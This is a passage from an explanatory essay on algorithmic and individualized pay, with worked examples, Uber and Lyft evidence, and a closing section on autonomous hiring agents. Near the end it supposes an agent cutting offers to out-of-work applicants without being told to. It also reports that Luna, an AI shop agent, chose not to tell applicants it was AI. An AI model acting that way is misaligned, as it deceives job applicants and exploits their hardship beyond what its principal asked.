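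If the employer sets pay by address, it offers locals $17 and commuters $19. It still hires twelve people, now seven locals and five commuters. Its earnings rise to $74 and worker surplus falls to $37. The combined gain drops by $1 because the employer has replaced a local with a commuter who needs about a dollar more to take the job.

The economist A. C. Pigou found this pattern in 1920 for straight-line demand curves. *Good Data and Bad Data* (Farboodi, Haghpanah and Shourideh, 2025) extends it to partial information. In its model, data reveals a customer's type but never exactly what that customer would pay. The paper identifies a broad family of demand curves, including straight lines, for which every additional piece of data lowers both consumer surplus and total surplus. One condition is that each group's best price lies within the range where the other groups also respond to price.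 The split between locals and commuters meets this condition, but the split at $17 does not.

Farboodi and colleagues look for such blanket results because a regulator can rarely monitor how a firm uses its data. A rule on collecting data is easier to enforce, but it makes sense only if the data is harmful regardless of what else the firm knows.

An outsider can sometimes tell whether workers lost without knowing any reservation wages. *Price Discrimination and Revealed Consumer Welfare* (Thereze and Vaidya, 2026) bounds the change in consumer welfare using only prices and quantities from before and after a seller splits its market. In the commuting example, seven locals now earn $1 less and five commuters gain at most $1 each, so workers as a group lose at least $2. Thereze and Vaidya's formula puts the loss at no more than $3.72, and the true loss is $3. The method assumes that nothing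 else changed and that the firm chose the most profitable prices both times.

### A test with real prices

The best evidence on which of these cases is typical comes from prices charged to consumers and businesses. For *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2022) worked with ZipRecruiter, a recruitment site that charges companies a monthly fee. They showed new customers randomly chosen prices and trained a model to predict how customers with different characteristics would respond. They then tested the model's recommended prices on a second group.

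ZipRecruiter had been charging $99 a month. In the model, the best single price was $327, which would raise profit by 55 percent. Personalized prices would add another 19 percent. Much of the extra profit therefore required no personal data at the point of sale. It came from market power the company had not been using, as with the employer who pays $18 when $17 would be more profitable.

Personalized prices cut total customer surplus by 25 percent compared with the best single price, even though 63 percent of customers would pay less. A minority with a high willingness to pay lost more than everyone else gained. Dubé and Misra also simulated 62 ways of limiting which data the company could use. All 62 left customers with less surplus than the single price did, and the best preserved 87 percent of the single-price surplus. More data did not always mean larger losses, since using all six categories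 of data left customers 1.4 percent better off than using one particular set of three.

Even with all its data, the company would earn only 30 percent of the profit that perfect discrimination would bring. ZipRecruiter also capped its personalized prices at $499, and with that cap the loss of customer surplus shrank from 25 percent to 2 percent. (A wage floor is the equivalent for pay.)

At ZipRecruiter, the customers who lost from personalized prices tended to be larger companies offering good job benefits, while smaller companies tended to gain. Dubé and Misra suggest that someone who cares about inequality could therefore prefer personalized prices. In a labour market, the effect may well be the opposite. Someone with savings can hold out for a better offer, while someone behind on the rent may take the first one. A low reservation wage does not always reflect hardship, since a person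 may live next door to the job or enjoy the work, but where it does, the poorest workers lose the most from individualized pay.

### Learning from what workers accept

An employer can learn a worker's reservation wage by making an offer and seeing whether the worker takes it. *Contract Renegotiation and Coasian Dynamics* (Hart and Tirole, 1988) analyses the equivalent problem for a seller and a repeat buyer. Each purchase reveals something about what the buyer would pay, and the seller may be unable to promise not to exploit that information. Buyers who foresee this have a reason to turn down good deals. Economists call this the ratchet effect, because each acceptance sets a less generous starting point for the next offer.

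*Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Kala 2026, preliminary draft) adapts the idea to a ride-hailing company and a driver over two periods. The four people from the earlier case can stand in for the drivers. The company offers each of them an hour's work this week and another next week. A driver who would work for $10 knows that if she accepts now, the company will offer her $10 next week. If she refuses, it will assume she wants $17 and offer her that, $7 more than she needs. If she values a dollar next week at 90 cents today, refusing is worth $6.30 to her, so she accepts this week only if the offer is at least $16.30.

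Her foresight lowers the employer's profit. If the employer could not recognize returning workers, it would pay $10 in both weeks, hire three people each week and earn $84 in total. When it does recognize them, it has to offer $16.30 in the first week and earns $23.10 on the three who accept. In the second week it pays everyone exactly their reservation wage and earns $49, for a total of $72.10. Liang's lecture notes on Hart and Tirole give the same ranking for services sold period by period, where a seller that recognizes its customers but cannot commit to future prices earns less than one whose customers are anonymous.

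If workers instead think only about this week's pay, they accept $10 immediately. The employer then earns $42 in the first week and $49 in the second, or $91 in total.

Short-sighted workers lose most when the employer had been paying some of them more than they would have accepted. Suppose an employer has five potential workers who would each produce $24. Two would work for $10 and the other three want $17. The employer earns $35 by paying everyone $17, compared with $28 by offering only $10, so it pays $17. If workers look ahead, finding out who would take $10 costs the employer more than it brings in, and the wage stays at $17. If they don't, the employer offers $10 in the first week, sees who accepts, and pays those two $10 from then on. In Kala's model, screening foresighted drivers is profitable only when more than half of them have the low reservation wage, but with short-sighted drivers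 and the numbers above, about a third is enough.

Poverty can have the same effect as short-sightedness. Someone whose rent is due on Friday may understand the game and still value a dollar next week at only 30 cents today. By the same arithmetic, she would accept $12.10 this week. An employer that could tell how urgently people needed money would pay less to find out the lowest wage they would accept.

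Kala concludes that drivers can raise their earnings by rejecting some good offers early on. This advice has limits outside the model, which has only one driver. On a busy platform, another courier may take the rejected trip, so the first courier loses the work and the company learns little of use. Refusing also hides nothing from an employer that has bought data on a person's debts. A refusal rate measures how selective someone is but not why, which matters for interpreting the evidence from Uber.

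### What holds employers back

Pay can't fall as far when a rival employer also has data on the worker. Suppose a woman with a reservation wage of $12 an hour would bring in $24 an hour at either of two employers, and she values the shorter commute to one of them at $3 an hour. If both employers know this, the more distant one will bid up to $24, so the nearer one has to pay $21. If only the nearer one knows this and the other posts a standard wage of $17, the nearer one can hire her for $14. If there is no rival, she gets $12. *The Source of Data Value* (2026) finds the same pattern in a model of two sellers. When both have the customer's data, the better-matched seller can charge only for its advantage over the other. When only one has the data, it can charge nearby customers a high personalized price and leave them little surplus.

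Who holds the data can therefore matter as much to workers as how much data exists. If a platform has years of records on a courier and its competitors know nothing about her, it is in the same position as the nearer employer that pays $14. The protection also depends on rivals having a vacancy and making an offer.

Fairness is another restraint. Card, Mas, Moretti and Saez (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, told a random selection of University of California employees about a website that listed their colleagues' salaries. Those who earned less than the typical person in their unit and occupation became less satisfied and more likely to look for another job, while those who earned more became no more satisfied.

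Breza, Kaur and Shamdasani (2018), in *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality*, tested whether resentment over unequal pay affects work. In a month-long experiment with manufacturing workers in India, they randomly varied whether members of a small production unit earned the same daily wage or different ones. Workers in the unequal units produced less and missed more days than workers paid the same wage in equal units. The effect disappeared when workers could easily see that their better-paid colleagues produced more. Pay differences based on reservation wages lack this justification, because the better-paid worker may produce no more than the others.

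In the example, perfect discrimination doubles the employer's earnings compared with a single wage. Resentment would cancel that gain only if it reduced what each worker brought in from $24 to about $19.90, a fall of 17 percent. Splitting workers into two groups brings a much smaller gain, which a fall of about 5 percent would cancel. Workers' sense of fairness is therefore a better defence against crude discrimination than against the precise kind. It also requires workers to know what others earn. Couriers who rarely meet and see only their own offers may not find out, whereas factory workers who eat lunch together will.

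Uniform pay policies are a further obstacle to individual wages. *National Wage Setting* (Hazell, Patterson, Sarsons and Taska, 2022) documents companies that post one wage nationwide. These companies already forgo the profit they could make by varying pay between places, let alone between workers. Software can reduce the administrative cost of abandoning a uniform policy, but it does not remove the risk of offending staff.

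Posted wages are especially common in less-skilled jobs. Kline suggests that employers there may know less about workers' alternatives, or have less reason to find out. It would hardly be worth a manager's time to spend an hour researching the lowest wage a shelf-stacker would accept. If software can make that estimate for a fraction of a cent, wage-setting could change most in jobs that have traditionally had one advertised rate.

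### Using power and gaining power

Critics of individualized pay often claim both that data lets employers use more of the power over wages they already have, and that platforms increase that power by making it harder to leave or by worsening the alternatives. The example so far illustrates only the first claim, because the fourteen people kept the same alternatives throughout and only the employer's knowledge changed.

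Now suppose the employer learns nothing, but everyone's best alternative becomes $2 an hour worse. A rival may have closed, or workers may have built up ratings that no other platform recognizes. Reservation wages now run from $8 to $22. The most profitable single wage falls from $17 to $16, and the markdown rises from 29 to 33 percent. The labour supply elasticity drops from about 2.4 to 2, so the employer has more power in the strict sense.

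Worker surplus is a misleading measure here. It rises from $24.50 to $32, even though the seven people who already had jobs each earn a dollar less. It rises only because workers' alternatives have got worse. A study that found growing surplus on a platform would therefore have to check whether its workers' alternatives had worsened.

Legal restrictions on changing jobs can have a similar effect without any algorithm. Kline notes that guest-worker programmes can leave immigrants unable to move freely between employers, which may allow larger markdowns. Banning individualized pay would not help those workers, because their employers can still underpay them at a posted rate.

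The two effects also add up. An employer that worsened everyone's alternatives by $2 and learned their reservation wages would pay an average of $15 and earn $126 an hour, $77 more than its original $49. Knowing the reservation wages alone would account for $49 of that increase, and the other $28 would come from making the alternatives of fourteen workers worse by $2 each.

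## Do companies already pay people differently for the same work?

The clearest evidence of individualized pay would be two people seeing different offers for the same job at the same moment, and a record of what the company knew about each of them. Outsiders rarely get such records, so they have relied on drivers' trip histories, interviews, phones compared side by side, and software vendors' marketing material. Most of what they have learned concerns Uber.

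Average pay is a poor guide to whether an employer tailors wages. It can stay the same when tailoring starts, as in the worked example, and it can fall when an employer cuts a posted rate for everyone.

### Uber's British drivers before and after 2023

Uber used to pay British drivers by time and distance and keep a fixed share of each fare, at first 20 percent and later 25. In February 2023 it introduced what it calls dynamic pricing in London, and by that summer it had extended the system to the rest of the UK. The fare and the driver's pay now vary separately, so Uber's share changes from trip to trip. The app does not show drivers what the passenger paid, and Uber forbids them to ask. Such a system could produce dynamic pay, individualized pay or both.

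*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 1.5 million trips that 258 Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. The drivers used data-protection law to get their records from Uber, with help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's pay per hour logged on | £22.20 | £19.06 |
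| Driver's pay per hour on a job | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's median share of the fare | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's mean share of the fare | 25% | 25% |
| What Uber kept per hour of driving, after paying the driver | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The first two rows compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation and before deducting costs such as fuel and insurance. The last row compares January 2020 to February 2022 with March 2023 to October 2024.

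The two pay figures differ because Uber counts only the time from accepting a job to dropping off the passenger, while an employment tribunal also counted the time drivers spend waiting for a job. Pay per hour logged on fell 14 percent, but pay per hour on a job fell only 3 percent. Dividing one figure by the other suggests that drivers were on a job for about 60 percent of their logged-on time before the change and 53 percent after it. About four fifths of the fall in pay per hour logged on therefore came from longer waits, and the rest from lower pay per hour on a job. In most months since 2023, drivers spent more time waiting for a job than carrying passengers.

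Something other than dynamic pricing may have lengthened the waits. Drivers at a workshop for the study complained that Uber had recruited too many people, and one put the number of new drivers at 10,000. Since Uber does not pay for waiting, extra drivers cost it very little. Binns and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic or the number of drivers. The "before" year may also include part of the shift to dynamic pricing. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* dates the end of time-and-distance pay to 2020 onwards and Uber's variable commission in the UK to 2022.

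Uber's mean share of fares stayed at 25 percent, as the company had said, but it kept 38 percent more per hour of driving. This can happen if Uber takes a larger percentage of expensive fares. Suppose one passenger pays £10 and another £30. At 25 percent of each fare, Uber keeps £10. At 15 percent of the first and 35 percent of the second, its average share is still 25 percent, but it keeps £12. Some of the 38 percent increase may have other causes, because the earlier period includes the pandemic and Binns and colleagues mention no inflation adjustment for this figure.

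They also report that on trips where Uber's share is higher, passengers pay more per minute and drivers earn less per minute. They conclude that drivers are worse off when they choose higher-value fares. But sorting trips by Uber's share produces this pattern almost automatically. For example, suppose fares are either £10 or £20, drivers get either £8 or £12, and all four combinations are equally common. Uber's share is highest when the fare is £20 and the driver gets £8, and Uber loses money when the fare is £10 and the driver gets £12. High shares therefore go with high fares and low pay, even though the fare has no effect on pay in this example.

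Uber replied that it does "not recognise the figures", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). It points out that UK drivers earned more than £1 billion between January and March 2025, up from the year before, and that each driver gets a weekly breakdown of what Uber and the driver received. But total earnings can rise while hourly pay falls if there are more drivers or they work longer hours.

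Worker Info Exchange International has filed a collective action in Amsterdam on behalf of Uber drivers in seven countries, and it commissioned the consultancy Oxera to estimate their losses. *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (Richardson, 2026) reports Oxera's estimate that affected UK drivers lost an average of £5,300 a year from 2021, with hourly pay down £3.44 in real terms. For the Netherlands, the estimates are €7,500 a year from 2022 and €7.15 an hour. These figures come from one side in a lawsuit, and they measure how much drivers lost under dynamic pay, not whether two drivers would have been offered different pay for the same work.

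### Unequal earnings and unpredictable pay

If Uber tailored pay to individuals, some drivers should have done much worse than others. Binns and colleagues had data on 114 drivers for the whole period from February 2022 to February 2024. These drivers' average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07, with 93 worse off and 21 better off. The researchers call this a larger drop than the one among all drivers, but it was £1.45, compared with £3.14 for all drivers. Perhaps these figures, unlike the earlier ones, are not adjusted for inflation.

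The groups of 93 and 21 drivers had earned similar amounts before the change, and then their pay diverged. The researchers formed the groups according to whose pay had risen and whose had fallen, so any two years of earnings would produce such a split. The groups did not clearly differ in hours worked or years of experience, but the drivers who kept or raised their hourly pay did tend to accept slightly more of the jobs Uber offered them.

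This last finding seems to conflict with the idea that Uber makes its worst offers to drivers who accept everything, but both could be true. A driver who takes every job spends less time waiting, so hourly pay can hold up even if each trip pays less.

Drivers can also earn different amounts even when the company treats them all alike. Equitable Growth's *How artificial intelligence uncouples hard work from fair wages* cites research, conducted with Uber's chief economist, in which women drivers earned about 7 percent less than men, although neither the pay formula nor the dispatch system depended on gender. Dang, Lu and colleagues (2025) attribute such differences to experience on the platform, choice of area and driving speed in *Uncovering Disparities in Rideshare Drivers' Earning and Work Patterns*.

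Dang and colleagues' own study used trip records that the city of Chicago publishes. Late-evening and overnight work and trips around the airport and the city centre brought in more per hour. The records show what passengers paid but not what drivers received, and they do not identify drivers, so the researchers had to make up plausible working days by linking each trip to another that began nearby soon after it ended. Data like these can reveal differences by time and place, but not whether two drivers would have received different offers for the same trip.

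A survey of drivers might fill that gap, but it may not show why their pay differs. *Evaluating Fairness in Black-box Algorithmic Markets* (2024) found that rideshare drivers' hourly wages varied with race or ethnicity, health insurance, time on the platform and working hours. Without company data, the study could not separate discrimination from other causes.

Binns and colleagues also examined whether pay was predictable, since experienced drivers rely on knowing roughly what a trip will pay. They trained statistical models on one year's trips to predict pay from more than 60 details, such as distance, duration and time of day, and tested them on the next year's trips. A score of 1 means the predictions are perfect, 0 means they are no better than guessing the average, and a negative score means they are worse. The model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but the model trained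 on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

The researchers take this as a sign that drivers' old knowledge had lost its value. But their model trained on trips from 2017 scored 0.79 on trips from 2023 and 0.83 on trips from 2024, which should not happen if past patterns had stopped predicting pay. The problem probably lies partly in the 2022 records, because Uber changed how it recorded fares in February of that year, and a linear model can fail badly when one of its inputs changes meaning.

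The tests within a single year are more relevant to individualized pay. The model scored 0.86 in both 2022 and 2023 and 0.89 in 2024, so trip details explained about as much of the driver's pay after the change as before. This leaves limited room for large personal adjustments, unless some trip details are linked to who is driving, as they might be if certain people work mainly at the airport. An adjustment of a few percent could easily fall within the variation the model failed to explain.

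The 258 drivers may also be unrepresentative. They are a tiny fraction of the roughly 100,000 in the UK, and were slightly younger on average than drivers generally. All of them had signed up with an organization that campaigns against Uber's pay system. People with grievances may be more likely to volunteer, which could exaggerate the fall in pay. It would not explain how much Uber's share varied from trip to trip, because those figures come directly from the company's records.

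### What the American rollout adds

Comparing places where the pay system has changed with places where it has not yet changed can rule out more of the alternative explanations. Uber made this comparison possible in 2022 as it rolled out a new system in American cities. Drivers there began to see a fixed amount for each trip, along with the pick-up and drop-off points, before deciding whether to accept. The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) quotes an Uber spokesman as saying that drivers would make less on long trips but should earn more on short ones.

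Cities switched at different times, so Kala compares those that had switched with those that had not. Suppose average pay per trip falls from $12 to $11 in a city that has switched, and rises from $12 to $12.20 over the same months in a city that has not. If pay in the two cities would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the switch lowered pay by $1.20. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of nationwide changes such as inflation, but it can mislead if Uber first switched the cities where pay was already about to fall.

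According to a 2026 seminar abstract, the new system significantly lowered average earnings per trip and made pay more personalized, which increased inequality among drivers. Passengers paid lower fares, and drivers waited less between trips. Earnings per trip fell further for drivers who rejected fewer offers. The abstract doesn't give the size of these effects.

Shorter waits can keep hourly pay steady even when pay per trip falls. A driver who makes two trips an hour at $12 each earns $24. If pay drops to $11 a trip but shorter waits allow 2.2 trips an hour, she earns $24.20, though she drives more and burns more fuel. In Britain, Binns and colleagues found longer waits and higher fares. Kala's American result is better evidence of the algorithm's effect, because Kala's study has a comparison group and theirs does not. The results may also differ because Uber used its system differently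 in the two countries or recruited more drivers in one of them.

The finding about rejections is the best evidence so far that Uber adjusts pay to each driver's reservation wage, the lowest pay that driver will accept. Kala says it is consistent with Uber's algorithm learning this minimum from each driver's decisions.

The same finding could arise even if Uber didn't personalize its offers, because drivers choose which trips to accept. Suppose that before the switch, two drivers accepted trips without knowing the pay, and each driver's trips paid $6, $8, $10, $12 and $14, an average of $10. After the switch, Uber cuts the pay for every trip by a dollar but shows it in advance, and both drivers see the same five offers. One still takes every trip and averages $9, a dollar less than before. The other takes only the three best-paid trips and averages $11, a dollar more than before.

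This is a serious alternative because the system that let Uber set each trip's pay also gave drivers the information they needed to choose. Records of accepted trips alone cannot distinguish the two explanations. With records of all offers, including rejected ones, a researcher could check whether drivers with different histories were offered different amounts for similar trips. Drivers who get worse offers presumably reject more of them. That would make choosy drivers look worse paid, so this possible bias would not explain Kala's finding that they are better paid.

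Another American study has been used to support a stronger claim than its data can establish. Len Sherman of Columbia Business School examined 50,000 trips by three veteran Uber drivers in Florida and Texas. They kept 80 to 85 percent of what passengers paid in Uber's early years and about 60 percent after pay cuts in 2019. By 2026, drivers in many American cities were getting less than half. *Your next performance management system might work like Uber* (Sellers, 2026) presents the study as an account of how algorithmic pricing finds the lowest pay a worker will accept. Uber's share would grow if that were happening, but it would also grow if the company raised fares and left drivers' pay unchanged.

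Sherman also compared 100 nearly identical trips by one driver on the same 60-mile route. The insurance and operating costs that Uber reported ranged from $13.75 to $50. The day, time and type of service did not explain the variation, but reported costs were higher when fares were higher and when driver pay was lower. Sellers concludes that the algorithm is "pricing workers". However, the reported costs come out of the gap between fare and pay, so they tend to be larger when the gap is larger. The comparison casts doubt on how Uber accounts for its costs, but because it covers only one driver, it can't show whether another driver would have received a different offer.

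### Phones on one table

Some drivers have compared their offers directly. Michigan Public (2023) describes two brothers who opened their Uber apps in the same room and saw nearly identical jobs, with slightly better pay for one of them. The largest such test described here took place in West Hollywood, where More Perfect Union, a media organization that covers labour issues, put seven drivers in a room with their phones on a table. *What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room* (Gardner) reports the results.

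In about 45 minutes, 46 Uber rides appeared on more than one phone. The pay offered differed on 29 of them, by an average of 12 cents. The drivers then spent about 15 minutes on Lyft, where 32 rides appeared and the pay offered differed on 31. The highest and lowest Lyft offers differed by an average of $1.54.

A 12-cent gap is small enough that it could have an ordinary cause, such as phones on the same table reporting locations a few metres apart or offers arriving a few seconds apart. The gap for Uber was 7 cents when two drivers saw different amounts and 15 cents when more than three did, but the gap between the highest and lowest amounts tends to grow as more amounts are compared. Small gaps can still add up to a lot of money. Sergio Avedian, who helped run the test, pointed out that Uber handles 2.7 billion trips a quarter, so one cent per trip comes to $27 million.

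Lyft's $1.54 is much harder to explain by location or rounding. It is good evidence that Lyft showed different people different pay for the same ride, at least in that room on that day. The reason is unknown. Lyft could have been using data on each driver, varying offers at random to see how drivers respond, or applying a bonus that some of them qualified for. Uber, for example, says it adds $1 a ride for drivers of electric cars. Only using data on each driver would clearly be individualized pay as defined here.

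If pay depends on the driver, the same person should tend to get the lowest offer ride after ride, whereas random variation should spread the lowest offers among the drivers. Knowing who got the lowest offer each time would therefore help to narrow down the cause, but Gardner reports only the gaps. San Francisco Public Press' *Drivers Protest Uber's Black Box Fare System* mentions other tests with both apps that gave similar results, which makes a fluke less likely but leaves the cause just as uncertain.

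### Choosing who sees which trip

Uber denies personalizing fares to individual drivers and says it ignores race, ethnicity, acceptance rate, total earnings and trip history when calculating them (New Hampshire Public Radio, 2023). In a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described "targeting of different trips to different drivers" based on their preferences or behaviour, with the aim of "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver" (quoted in Binns and colleagues).

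The two statements can both be true. Suppose Uber has an £8 trip and a £12 trip of the same length, and two drivers nearby. One has often accepted £8 for such a trip and the other never has. If Uber offers the £8 trip to the first driver and the £12 trip to the second, each trip has a single price that doesn't depend on any driver's history. The drivers still earn different amounts for the same work because of what Uber knows about them.

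A side-by-side test would miss this, because it compares only the rides that appear on several phones. A rule requiring every driver to see the same price for a given trip would miss it too. It is uncertain whether Uber does this, because the chief executive was speaking partly about a future direction and gave investors no detail. He also mentioned drivers' preferences, and matching drivers with trips they like could benefit them. For example, a driver who wants to finish near home may gladly take less for a trip that ends there.

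Much of what drivers report is about this choice of who gets which work. *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (Dubal, 2023) draws on several years of fieldwork with on-demand workers who were organizing, and CBS News' *How companies get inside gig workers' heads* reports that it involved hundreds of interviews. A driver named Domingo told Dubal that he had finished 95 of the 96 trips he needed for a $100 bonus, then waited 45 minutes in a busy area for the last one. He thought the algorithm was passing him over for drivers who were further from their bonuses, and said there was "no way to verify that".

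Another driver, Nicole, worked for Lyft on Saturdays until she had made $200 for her mortgage. According to Equitable Growth's account, which Dubal co-wrote, her earnings per shift fell by as much as $50 within two months and by another $50 over the next year. This might have happened because the app had inferred her target and her need for money, or because Lyft had signed up many more drivers in her city. Nicole could see only her own earnings, so she couldn't tell which.

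Interviews are weak evidence of what an algorithm calculates, but much better evidence of what workers can find out and how they respond. Khurram, an Uber driver in London, told the Trades Union Congress, Britain's union federation, that he accepts poor offers because he keeps thinking someone else will take them if he doesn't. Sharp's *The human price of dynamic pay* presents his account with those of ten other platform workers. If many drivers think as Khurram does, a platform can find takers for low offers without knowing any driver's reservation wage.

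Binns and colleagues never compared two drivers' offers for the same job, and the 93 losers and 21 winners in their study did different trips at different times. Sharp therefore goes too far in saying the study found drivers getting different pay for the same work "due to what appears to be personalised algorithmic decisions".

Amazon, which also features in Dubal's research, told CBS News that its Flex delivery drivers can set their own schedules and earn more than $26 an hour on average. That average doesn't show whether drivers receive different offers for the same work.

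### Software for call centres and hospitals

Outside gig work, most of the evidence concerns products employers can buy. For Equitable Growth, Dubal and the political scientist Wilneida Negrón reviewed 500 companies that sell AI products for managing workers. They judged 20 highly likely to produce what they call surveillance pay. Nine of the 20 sell across industries, five make products for customer service, four for health care, one for deliveries and one for manufacturing. Sixteen link their products directly to payroll or personnel systems. Most of the products don't show workers the data or reasoning behind their pay.

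Surveillance pay is broader than individualized pay based on reservation wages. It includes any system that uses automated monitoring to set bonuses, penalties or pay bands. A call-centre worker who loses a bonus because software scored her calls badly is subject to surveillance pay, even if the same rule applies to everyone. The review criticizes many vendors for applying identical performance standards to very different jobs. Such a system may be harsh or inaccurate, but it is hardly based on the least each person would accept.

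Errors in these systems can cost people money. The review repeats a case from the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, in which a company's AI cameras penalized van drivers when other cars cut them off, and drivers lost bonuses as a result. However, the cameras were meant to measure how safely people drove, not the lowest pay they would accept.

A vendor's website describes what the vendor says its product can do and sometimes names large companies that have bought it, but it doesn't show which features a customer has switched on. Dubal and Negrón name Intuit, Salesforce and Colgate-Palmolive among the employers that use tools from the vendors they examined, but a company could buy software to score calls and never connect the scores to wages. They therefore word their claims cautiously, writing that some products "appear to" combine live performance data with pay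 and that others "very likely" lead to automated wage calculations. Another group of products has no link to pay systems based on performance measures, but they "suspect" that customers use these products when deciding on compensation.

The figure of 20 out of 500 also doesn't mean that 4 percent of employers do this, because a single vendor may have thousands of customers or almost none. Marketing can overstate or understate the practice, since vendors exaggerate what their software can do but have little reason to advertise that it lowers wages. Payroll records from before and after an employer installed one of these systems would be far more informative.

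Apps that fill hospital shifts could buy data on nurses' debts and offer less to those who owe more, because they are less able to refuse. This would be a textbook case of tuning pay to reservation wages, and it is technically plausible. One claim is that apps already do this, but the sources that come closest to it describe only a possibility. AI Now Institute's *Life Under the Algorithm* points to research on nursing apps that allocate shifts, set pay and monitor performance, but that description doesn't mention debt. Dubal told CBS News that companies could combine credit data and information about unpaid rent with what they already know. Teachout's example about debt was also hypothetical.

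Confirming the claim would require a contract for the data, a company document describing its use, or a comparison of pay offers to nurses with different debts but the same qualifications and shifts. Without any of these, the claim should be considered unsubstantiated. Even without credit data, an app could infer which nurses will accept low pay by tracking who keeps taking poorly paid shifts.

### How strong is each claim?

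It is well established that Uber drivers' pay is opaque and variable, and Lyft drivers likewise do not see what the passenger pays or how the company calculates their share. Uber disputes the word "opaque" because it shows drivers each offer in advance and sends them a weekly summary. But a driver in London who sees £12 for a trip still cannot tell whether the passenger paid £14 or £24. The evidence that pay has become opaque in this way outside gig work is much weaker, since it rests mainly on what vendors offer.

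Ride-hailing apps probably do sometimes pay drivers differently for the same job. The Lyft result is difficult to explain otherwise, and Kala's abstract reports more personalization after Uber's switch. It is uncertain how often this happens and how much money is involved. For Uber, the available comparisons suggest that pay differs only slightly when drivers are offered the same ride. Differences in which rides each driver sees could be larger, but they have not been measured.

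The claim that companies tune pay to reservation wages is plausible but unproven. Uber has the data and a clear financial reason to do it, and drivers who reject few offers lost more per trip. But Uber explicitly denies that acceptance rates affect fares, and choosy drivers may simply pick better trips. A record of every offer made to a few thousand drivers, including the offers they refused, would probably be enough to decide between these explanations. The evidence here includes no measured case from hospitals, call centres or warehouses.

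## What would an autonomous agent add to today's pay algorithms?

Uber's pay system works within choices that Uber's staff made about data and formulas, however it uses drivers' histories. A pay-setting agent would make many of those choices itself. Suppose a café owner tells an agent to staff the weekend shifts and keep costs down. The agent looks up what nearby cafés pay, reads the applications and estimates the lowest wage each candidate would accept. It makes an offer, revises its estimate based on the reply and decides what to offer next. It repeats these steps until the shifts are full, and starts again when someone quits.

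### Four offers to find a reservation wage

Suppose a courier's reservation wage is $15 an hour. An agent has one hour of work to offer her each day, and its only information is that her reservation wage is between $10 and $24, the range in the worked example. A simple method is to offer the midpoint of the remaining range.

| Day | Offer | Her reply | Range left | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | $10 to $24 | $14 |
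| 1 | $17 | Accepts | $10 to $17 | $7 |
| 2 | $13.50 | Refuses | $13.50 to $17 | $3.50 |
| 3 | $15.25 | Accepts | $13.50 to $15.25 | $1.75 |
| 4 | $14.38 | Refuses | $14.38 to $15.25 | $0.87 |

Each answer halves the range, so four offers narrow it to less than a dollar, and eight would narrow it to about five cents. From the fifth day the agent can offer $15.25 and expect her to accept. She then earns 25 cents more than her reservation wage, compared with $2 more at the posted rate of $17.

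With this courier, the search costs the employer money. She works only two of the four hours, so the employer earns $15.75 instead of the $28 it would have earned by paying her $17 an hour. After that, it earns $1.75 more per hour she works than it would at $17, so it needs seven more hours to catch up.

Across the example's fourteen workers, the search costs the employer nothing. In every round, seven accept at an average of $17, so the employer earns $49, the same as under the best single wage. After four rounds, it can pay nearly everyone the top of their remaining range and earn about $92 an hour. Worker surplus falls from $24.50 under the single wage to about $5.80.

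The lowest pay a real worker will accept is harder to learn. The courier may need $15 on a quiet Tuesday and $19 when she has to pay a babysitter, so her old answers go out of date. She may also realize that the agent is learning from her answers and refuse good offers on purpose, which is the ratchet effect again. An employer filling a permanent job makes each candidate only one or two offers, so an agent would have to learn from earlier applicants or from what the candidate tells it.

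### What a pay algorithm cannot already do

A large platform can run most of this loop without an agent. Uber has years of data on its drivers and enough trips to test almost any change in pay. An agent would add more for employers that have little data and that talk to the people they hire.

An ordinary pay algorithm works from recorded data such as location, hours and past refusals. An agent can also use conversation. If an applicant says, "I'm on $14 at the bakery, but this would mean a second bus," the agent learns about as much about the lowest pay they would accept as it would from making three offers, without anyone having to turn down work. An applicant who also mentions an eviction notice reveals even more. Applicants can bluff, though, and an agent that accepts every claim to need $20 will overpay.

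An agent can also bargain. When a courier rejects a trip in an app, the offer usually disappears. An agent could instead add 50 cents or offer a better shift at the same pay. Human managers do this for a few hires a year, whereas an agent could do it for every shift. But bargaining doesn't always favour the employer, because workers who get better offers after refusing will learn to refuse.

An agent would also make wage experiments easier to run, but a small employer would learn very little from them. In the worked example, half of the fourteen people would accept $17 and 57 percent would accept $18. An employer that offered the two wages at random would need about 760 applicants at each wage to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. A café with ten applicants a month would need more than twelve years to get that many. A vendor whose agent hired for thousands of cafés could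 get enough results in a week by pooling them, although that raises the separate question of whether rival employers' agents could hold wages down together.

Agents might change pay the most at small employers. A barista who works 30 hours a week for 50 weeks costs $1,500 a year more at $18 an hour than at $17. No café would employ a pay analyst to find that saving, but an agent already interviewing applicants could look for it at almost no extra cost.

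The agent might also make low offers that nobody ordered. If an owner told it to fill forty shifts cheaply, it could find that applicants who say they are out of work accept lower pay, and start offering them less. The owner would see forty filled shifts and a smaller wage bill. With today's pay algorithms, a person at least has to choose the data that goes into the formula.

No documented case of this involves wages, but one involves what an agent told job applicants. Luna, an agent that runs a shop in San Francisco, did not always tell them that it was AI. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports Luna's explanation that being AI was "not something I'd lead with in a job listing" because it would put off good candidates. Luna made that choice itself, according to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, which summarizes the launch announcement.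 Withholding a fact that applicants would want to know helped Luna reach its goal.

### Andon Market

The shop, Andon Market, opened in April 2026 and sells books, candles and prints. Its owner, Andon Labs, is a startup that tests how well AI agents run real businesses. The startup signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours.

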